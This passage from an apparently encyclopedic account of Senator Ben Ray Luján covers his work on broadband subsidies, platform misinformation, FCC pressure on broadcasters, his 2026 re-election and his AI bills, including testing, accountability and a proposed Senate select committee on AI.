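To help families who could get broadband but couldn't afford it, the same 2021 law gave $14.2 billion to the Affordable Connectivity Program, another of Luján's priorities in the negotiations. The program took $30 a month off the internet bills of low-income households, and up to $75 on tribal lands. More than 23 million households signed up. At $30 a month each, their discounts would total over $8 billion a year. Congress had not added to the original sum, and the FCC stopped accepting applications in February 2024.

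John Thune and Ted Cruz, the senior Republicans on the subcommittee and the full committee, argued that most of the money went to households that already had broadband. In an FCC survey of recipients, 68 percent said they had previously had no service or only inconsistent service. Both claims could be true, because a family that lost its connection whenever it missed a payment would be an existing customer to Thune and Cruz but would have inconsistent service in the survey. But the survey relied on people's memories and could not show how many would have paid full price.

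Luján chaired a hearing on affordability in May 2024. He and a bipartisan group that included JD Vance also proposed amending an aviation bill to provide $6 billion for the subsidy and about $3 billion to help small carriers replace Chinese network equipment. The amendment never got a vote, and the subsidy ended on June 1. That December, Congress funded the equipment replacement in the annual defense bill but left out the subsidy, which suggests that the equipment funding had more Republican support.

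The other source of money is the Universal Service Fund, which spends around $8 billion a year on rural networks, discounts for poor households, rural health clinics, and connections for schools and libraries. Telephone companies pay a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls into the fund, and usually pass the cost on to customers. That revenue has shrunk as people have moved to services that are not charged, so the rate has risen above 30 percent. Adding the Affordable Connectivity Program to the fund without finding new contributors would roughly double the rate.

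Luján and Thune set up a bipartisan working group on the fund in 2023, and Luján relaunched it with Fischer in June 2025. The group's hardest problem was deciding who should pay. Charging internet providers would spread the cost but raise internet bills. Another option was to charge large technology companies, which profit from the networks but objected to paying. Cruz wanted Congress to vote on the money each year, which would give lawmakers more control but leave rural carriers less certain of their income when they borrow to build. Opponents of the fund went to court, arguing that Congress had unlawfully given the FCC the power to tax. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, 6–3, two weeks after the relaunch. The ruling saved the fund but removed the most urgent reason to agree on a replacement, and in August the group was still asking the public for ideas.

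Luján had more success, for a while, with a smaller change: using the fund for Wi-Fi on school buses. He had supported this since his House years because rural students can spend hours on the road. The FCC allowed it in 2023, and in 2024 it also let schools and libraries use the fund to lend out portable hotspots. Cruz argued that the law covered only classrooms and libraries, and that the hotspots would give children unsupervised internet access. The Senate voted 50–38 in May 2025 to cancel the hotspot rule, and the FCC ended support for both hotspots and bus Wi-Fi that September.

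Congress will probably return to broadband affordability in 2027. Doris Matsui, the top Democrat on the House communications subcommittee, put it at the center of her plans for the new Congress, according to Keith (*Matsui Puts Broadband Affordability, FCC Accountability at Center of Next Congress*, 2026).

### Health misinformation and Spanish-language posts

Luján's Senate work on online platforms began during the pandemic, well before he wrote AI bills. In April 2021 he and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked Facebook and Twitter to act against twelve people whom a campaign group had blamed for about two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content it studied. In July they introduced the Health Misinformation Act.

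The bill would have amended Section 230, the 1996 provision that generally prevents people from suing a website over what its users post. For example, if a user falsely writes that a named doctor poisoned patients with a vaccine, the doctor can sue the user for defamation but not the platform. Under the bill, a platform would have lost this protection when its algorithm promoted health misinformation related to a public health emergency that the government had declared. It would have kept its protection for posts it simply showed in chronological order. The secretary of health and human services would have issued guidance on what counted as misinformation.

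Free-speech advocates objected most to that last power. The First Amendment protects many false statements, and scientific advice changes, as it did on masks in 2020. A company afraid of lawsuits might also remove true but disputed posts, since it would gain little from leaving them up. The sponsors answered that people could still post whatever they liked. They wanted to hold companies responsible for choosing to promote harmful claims to a larger audience, and only during an emergency.

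That answer explains why the bill was not a ban, but not why a political appointee should define the category. The problem became much more concrete in 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., one of the twelve people on the campaign group's list, became health secretary.

The bill also had a practical weakness, because removing immunity does not create a right to sue. A false claim that vaccines contain microchips does not defame any particular doctor, and American courts have usually refused to hold publishers liable for readers who followed bad advice in a book. The bill, which never got out of committee, might therefore have left platforms free to promote much of the material its sponsors had in mind.

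Luján's campaign over Spanish-language posts raised fewer constitutional problems, at least at first. In July 2021 he, Klobuchar and Representative Tony Cárdenas led a letter asking Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Nextdoor how they moderated posts in Spanish and other languages. The campaign group Avaaz had found in 2020 that Facebook failed to label 70 percent of the Spanish-language coronavirus misinformation in the group's sample, compared with 29 percent in English. Luján later proposed the LISTOS Act, which would have required large platforms to moderate different languages more consistently and disclose their staffing for each. Congress did not pass it. Disclosure alone does not tell a company which opinions to remove, but critics of such letters saw a threat in any request from lawmakers who could also change Section 230.

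At a December 2021 hearing, the subcommittee examined how platforms use recommendation algorithms to hold people's attention. This was the hearing Luján's office listed under AI.

### The FCC and the broadcasters

Luján favored stricter limits on the government's role in speech when it threatened broadcasters. Eggerton reported that he had sponsored a House bill to stop the FCC from targeting broadcasters for their viewpoints and had criticized Trump for suggesting that a network should lose its license over unfavorable news.

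The issue returned in January 2025, when Carr became FCC chair and revived complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations over their election coverage. One concerned the editing of a CBS interview with Kamala Harris. CBS's parent company, Paramount, was waiting for FCC approval of a merger. It paid $16 million that July to settle Trump's lawsuit over the interview. The FCC approved the merger later that month, after the buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. Both companies denied a connection between the settlement and the approval.

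Luján and Ed Markey of Massachusetts proposed the Broadcast Freedom and Independence Act, which would bar the FCC from punishing a broadcaster for its viewpoint or attaching viewpoint conditions to a merger. The merger provision matters because the FCC rarely revokes a license but can hold up a deal worth billions of dollars by not ruling on it.

Carr argued in his defense that broadcasters must serve the public interest in return for free use of scarce public airwaves, an obligation that cable channels and websites don't have. The obligation is real but vague enough for an FCC chair to use selectively. In September 2025 Carr suggested that the FCC might act over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. ABC suspended Kimmel's show within hours and brought it back within a week. Cruz, who usually supported Carr, called the threat dangerous.

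At a Commerce Committee hearing that December, Luján asked Carr whether the FCC was an independent agency. Carr said it was not, because the law does not expressly bar the president from firing commissioners. Luján pointed out that the FCC's website described it as independent, and the agency removed the word during the hearing. The exchange drew wide attention and put Carr's position on the record, but it did not change the FCC's conduct or advance the bill. Luján's party will have more leverage from January 2027, when it can call Carr to hearings on its own schedule. Keith (2026) raised this prospect two days after the midterms in *Democratic Congress Could Put New Pressure on FCC Chairman Brendan Carr*.

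Luján's positions on platforms and broadcasters are hard to reconcile fully. He could argue that the Health Misinformation Act would have removed a legal privilege, while Carr was threatening punishment, but a broadcast license is also a privilege. In both cases, an official appointed by the president would help decide which speech put the privilege at risk.

### Re-election in 2026

Luján won the June 2026 Democratic primary with about 84 percent of the vote against Matt Dodson, an Air Force veteran and self-described democratic socialist. No Republican qualified for the primary ballot, but Larry Marker, a former oil and gas operator, won the party's nomination as a write-in candidate, which required at least 2,351 votes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Luján Secures Democratic Nomination in New Mexico Senate Race* (2026). By mid-October Luján had raised $9.1 million and Marker less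 than $100,000.

The Associated Press declared Luján the winner at 9 p.m. Eastern time on November 3, as the polls closed in New Mexico (*Democrat Ben Lujan wins reelection to U.S. Senate from New Mexico*, 2026). He had 69.4 percent in a partial count that night (Carrillo, *Ben Ray Lujan Cruising to Reelection to U.S. Senate Seat*, 2026). The final result was 63.3 to 36.7 percent, or 459,052 votes to 266,524. The state certified its results on November 24, with turnout just under 50 percent (Willis, *New Mexico certifies 2026 election results; statewide turnout falls below 50%*, 2026). Luján got about 15,000 fewer votes than in 2020, a presidential year, but his margin grew from 6 points to more than 26. A weak opponent and a very good year for Democrats helped.

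Democrats will hold 56 of the Senate's 100 seats in the Congress that opens in January 2027. On December 3 their leader, Chuck Schumer, named Luján vice chair of outreach, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026). Stanton's *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (2026) reported that he will serve under Bernie Sanders, the chair of outreach, and succeed Catherine Cortez Masto. The position is a party post with no authority over legislation. Schumer's announcement did not cover committee posts, including the chair of the communications subcommittee.

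## Artificial intelligence in the Senate work, 2023 to 2026

Luján's work on AI picked up in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He began by writing to agencies that could act without a new law, and by autumn he was backing bills.

### Letters to three agencies

In spring 2023 NTIA asked the public how the government should hold AI developers accountable. One option was audits, which check a system against a standard. Luján replied in June that audits should test whether a system works equally well in different languages, according to his office's *Amid Growing Concerns Over AI, Luján Pushes NTIA to Create and Implement*. He also wanted them to cover credit and pay for artists, safeguards against cloned voices and false election or health material, and protection of personal data.

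The language request extended his campaign over Spanish-language posts. A model learns less about a language when it has less good training text, and Luján warned that the resulting errors and scams would hurt immigrant communities. An auditor could test for this fairly easily by asking a system the same questions in English, Spanish and Navajo and comparing the answers.

His privacy request was much harder to meet. Luján wanted developers to enforce a "right to be forgotten" by deleting people's sensitive data on request. A company can remove a record from its training data, but a model already trained on that record has no separate copy to delete. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the record, which is very expensive for a large model. Luján did not say how developers should deal with this.

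NTIA's March 2024 report recommended independent audits of high-risk AI systems, as Luján and many others had urged, but the agency could only advise, so no company had to follow the recommendation.

Luján's second letter concerned campaign advertising. Federal law bars candidates from fraudulently claiming to speak or act for an opponent in a damaging way. The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission to clarify that the ban covers deceptive AI. The six commissioners split 3–3 on June 22, 2023, over whether to invite public comments on the request. Luján, Klobuchar and Representative Adam Schiff of California urged the commission to reconsider, according to the Office of Senator Luján's *Luján, Schiff, Klobuchar Lead Bicameral Letter Urging FEC to Reconsider AI Decision*. Luján had dealt with stolen documents when he ran the DCCC, and AI now made it easy to fabricate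 damaging material.

The main legal dispute was over how far the old law reached. The law plainly applies if a campaign sends voters a fake recording of its opponent quitting the race and pretends that the opponent sent it. The Republican commissioner Allen Dickerson argued that the law did not cover a campaign that put the recording in an advertisement naming itself as the sponsor, because the campaign was not pretending to act for anyone else.

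In August the commission voted unanimously to take comments on a revised petition, as the lawmakers had asked. But in September 2024, less than two months before the presidential election, it declined to write a new rule and instead issued an interpretation that existing law applies whatever technology a campaign uses. This settled the easy case but left it unclear how the law applies to the sponsored advertisement.

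The third letter, also from 2023, made a more modest request. Luján and Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the top Democrat on the House science committee, asked NIST to translate its voluntary framework for helping organizations identify and manage the risks of AI. They pointed out that NIST had already arranged dozens of translations of its cybersecurity and privacy guidance, and that Japan and Ukraine were among the countries using the cybersecurity material, according to *Luján, Lofgren Lead Letter Urging Multilingual Translation*, from Luján's Senate office. The request was mainly about American influence abroad, since countries that could not afford to write their own framework might adopt this one.

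### The 2023 accountability bill

Luján led two of the six main AI bills he backed between 2023 and 2025, and both were versions of the same proposal. His role is easy to overstate because his office puts his name first when it announces a bill.

| Bill | Lead sponsor | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| TEST AI Act of 2023 | Luján | Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024 |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023 | John Thune | Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024 |
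| AI CONSENT Act (2024) | Peter Welch | No committee vote |
| AIDE Act (2024) | Peter Welch | No committee vote |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (2024) | Maria Cantwell | Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024 |
| TEST AI Act of 2025 | Luján | Went to the Commerce Committee |

None of the first five reached a vote of the full Senate before that Congress ended in January 2025.

The most ambitious was the accountability bill, which Thune, Luján, Klobuchar and three other members of the Commerce Committee introduced in November 2023. It sorted AI systems by their use. A "high-impact" system was one built to make decisions about access to necessities such as housing, jobs, credit or health care. A "critical-impact" system helped run critical infrastructure, made decisions in criminal justice or collected biometric data without consent. To fall into either category, a system also had to pose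 a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights.

Suppose an electric utility wanted an AI system to control the flow of power across its grid. This would probably count as critical-impact, and the Office of Senator Luján's *Luján, Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023) sets out what would have followed:

1. The utility would write a detailed assessment of the system's risks, such as a faulty sensor reading that leads to a blackout, and explain how it manages them.
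2. The Commerce Department would send Congress and an advisory committee a five-year plan for testing such systems. The plan had to consider whether new standards were necessary, or whether an international standard was already good enough.
3. The department could then issue testing standards, after taking public comments.
4. The utility would certify that its own system met the standards, or apply for an exemption.
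5. If it later found that the system fell short, it would have to tell the department immediately and submit a plan to fix the problem. The department could order it to do more.

These duties fell on the utility because it used the system, even if it had bought the software from someone else. A bank that used AI to decide on loans would have had much less to do. Because its system would have been high-impact, the bank would have had to send the department a transparency report but not certify anything.

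The obvious weakness is that companies would have certified their own compliance, against standards shaped by an advisory committee drawn from industry. Roger Wicker, a Republican sponsor from Mississippi, saw the "light-touch framework" as a strength, because heavier rules might stifle a promising technology. Self-certification can work. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the system works tolerably well because regulators can buy a car and crash-test it. But that requires a test that everyone accepts and a regulator able to run it. In 2023 the government had few such tests for AI and little ability to run them.

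The bill's reach also depended heavily on the use a company declared. The certification rules covered uses such as running a power grid or deciding on mortgages, so they would not have applied to a laboratory that trained an AI system to design a more powerful successor. The bill directed NIST to support research on detecting unexpected behavior in AI systems, but this did not limit what a company could build. By late 2026, senators had become much more worried about AI that improves itself.

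### Testing at the national laboratories

Luján's TEST AI Act of 2023 sought to address the lack of tests by directing NIST to work with the Department of Energy on testbeds, which are controlled settings where engineers can try out a system before people rely on it. NIST has experience writing measurement standards, while the department's laboratories have supercomputers, large datasets and staff who can handle classified information. Some of the testbeds could have been classified, which matters when testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because a realistic test may itself contain dangerous information.

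Luján drew up the bill over several months of talks with the two agencies and with laboratories including Los Alamos and Sandia, both in New Mexico, according to the Office of Senator Luján's *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems*. His original partners were Dick Durbin of Illinois, Jim Risch of Idaho, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Thune. Luján, Durbin, Risch and Blackburn had founded the Senate National Labs Caucus earlier that year, and each represents a state with at least one national laboratory. These four senators had a local interest in sending work to the laboratories, which were also a sensible place for it.

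Luján introduced a narrower version in 2025, with Welch in place of Thune. According to the Office of Senator Luján's *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2025), the bill would set up a pilot program to develop ways of measuring AI systems, focusing on those federal agencies use. A working group would advise on standards for reliability, security, privacy and bias, and Congress would get a report on the results. NIST and the Energy Department were already evaluating models together, so part of the bill's purpose was to write an existing arrangement into law.

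The Future of AI Innovation Act likewise sought to make permanent the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST to develop tests and guidelines with companies. Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, led the bill. Luján signed on just before the Commerce Committee took it up, when more than 45 organizations were urging the committee to make the institute permanent, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. Their concern was justified, as the Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its title, and focused it more on American competitiveness. A law might not have prevented all of this, but it would have made the institute harder to change.

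### Personal data and research money

Welch, a Vermont Democrat, led the AI CONSENT Act of March 2024, which would have required online platforms to get people's express, informed consent before using their personal data to train AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have written the rules and treated violations as unfair or deceptive practices. A video-call company, for example, could not have buried permission in its terms of service and then trained a model on its customers' conversations.

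The bill also required an FTC study of de-identification, the removal of details that reveal whose data a company holds, according to the Office of Senator Luján's *Luján, Welch Introduce Bill to Require Online Platforms Receive Consumers’ Consent*. Even with the name deleted, if a record still gives a woman's age, small town and rare illness, software may be able to match her to a news story or a social media account. If companies can't reliably prevent such matches, a rule that exempts de-identified data would leave a large gap in privacy protection.

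Consent works best between a company and its own users. Luján had complained to NTIA that developers also scrape huge amounts of data from the internet. People have no obvious chance to refuse a company they have never dealt with. He raised much the same problem with Mark Zuckerberg in 2018, when he asked how people without Facebook accounts could opt out.

Luján and Welch's other bill, the AIDE Act, promoted AI. It would have created a National Science Foundation program for university research on AI that saves energy and other resources in fields such as farming, transportation, waste and electricity grids. Luján called himself a co-sponsor and linked the bill to smart grid research in New Mexico, according to his office's *Luján, Welch Introduce Bill to Support Research of Emerging AI-Enabled Green Technologies*.

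### State AI laws and broadband money

With no federal law on AI, states and cities wrote their own. Tennessee protected musicians from AI imitations of their voices, California required health providers to disclose when AI had written certain messages to patients, and New York City made employers audit automated hiring tools for bias. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most such laws for ten years.

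Republicans used a budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where opponents can usually block a bill that lacks 60 votes. But Senate rules bar these bills from including provisions that have little to do with the budget. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban in June as a condition on BEAD grants. States could keep enforcing their AI laws but would risk losing federal broadband money.

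Cruz later added $500 million to the program and said that the condition applied only to states that took a share of the new money. Critics, including Cantwell, thought the text also endangered grants that NTIA had already committed. For New Mexico, that reading put its existing $675 million at risk, in addition to a share of the new money that would have been about $8 million if NTIA had divided it in the same proportions as the old.

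Supporters of the ban made a serious argument that a company with ten employees selling a hiring tool nationwide could face dozens of different rules on audits, notices and record-keeping, without the money Google has for lawyers. California could also end up setting policy for the whole country, because few companies would build a separate product for one state. Supporters added that delay would help China.

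All of this supports a single national standard, but the ban did not contain one. It would have suspended the state laws and left Congress under much less pressure to agree on a replacement later. It would also have blocked state protections against voice cloning, which Luján had asked federal officials to address two years earlier.

Blackburn, who wanted to protect Tennessee's music law, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the ban. Luján voted for it, as did Cruz, who could see he had lost. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. The margin shows that the proposal had collapsed, but it is weak evidence of how many senators opposed national rules in principle or how strongly Luján felt.

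In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to withhold leftover BEAD money, as far as federal law allowed, from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. Cruz kept pressing for legislation. He called overriding state laws "an important priority of the president", but added that "we'll see where the votes are in Congress", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

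Under Fischer, the communications subcommittee held a hearing on a less divisive AI topic, its use by telephone and internet companies. AI software can predict where equipment will fail, move traffic around a congested line and spot an attack faster than a human operator. Luján asked about these uses, the oversight they need and AI's role in building networks with BEAD money, according to the Office of Senator Luján's *Ranking Member Luján Leads Telecommunications and Media Subcommittee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. The witnesses came from a broadband trade association, the equipment maker Cisco, a Vanderbilt University policy center and the Nebraska commission that regulates telephone companies, which does work much like that of the commission where Luján first held elected office.

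### The proposal for a select committee

On September 28, 2026, Luján asked Thune, by then the majority leader, and Schumer to create a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. A select committee deals with one subject and works alongside the standing committees. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported the next day that Luján said Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology.

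Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had already sent the same two leaders a similar request earlier that month. He cited warnings from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, one of whom, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI destroys humanity in the next decade at more than 10 percent. Gallego argued that Congress did not have to settle such estimates before acting. His office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee* describes a committee that would start work with the new Congress, have leaders from both parties and the power to issue subpoenas, and recommend legislation on subjects from national security to jobs and energy.

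Luján's timing was awkward because on September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might fail even to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. This could be a reason for a new committee, since the existing ones had not produced an agreement, or a sign that a bipartisan committee would get stuck on the same disagreements.

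Responsibility for AI is split among several Senate committees. The Judiciary Committee handles copyright, Armed Services handles military AI, and Energy and Natural Resources largely oversees the national laboratories. A company that trains one model for all these purposes may answer to several committees, none of which oversees all of its work. A select committee could hire specialist staff and follow AI full-time.

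Luján's own bills are weaker evidence for a select committee. The Commerce Committee approved three of them in one day in July 2024, but they died because the full Senate never voted on them. A select committee could not have changed that, and it might not even be able to send bills to the floor. The Senate Intelligence Committee, also a select committee, can do so, but many others can only investigate and make recommendations to the standing committees. Gallego's request for "actionable legislative recommendations" suggests that he had this weaker kind in mind.

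The proposal drew reservations from both parties, including from Cruz and from Ron Wyden of Oregon, the top Democrat on the Finance Committee.

Luján had asked for a committee that both parties would support, but the Democrats' victory in November gave the idea a more partisan purpose. On November 19 John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had sponsored the 2023 accountability bill with Luján, wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland about the contest for majority leader. Hickenlooper wanted a "day-one plan" that included outside testing of AI systems and clear rules for companies, and he suggested considering a ban on AI that improves itself without human control. He also proposed considering a select committee to complement the existing committees and help make Democrats the party that Americans trust on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

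Democrats would struggle to create a select committee without that support. The Senate creates one by resolution, which opponents can hold up indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end debate. With 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republicans. They have less need for a new committee to investigate companies, though, because they will control the existing committees and their subpoenas when Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) had already begun listing the investigations that Democrats were promising.

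Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026) described Senate Democrats as still debating how to set rules quickly. Gallego was still pushing for the select committee on November 25, along with a ban on AI that trains itself and safety checks on new models, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, called instead for a joint committee, which would include the House but require both chambers to agree. In early December the select committee was still a proposal.
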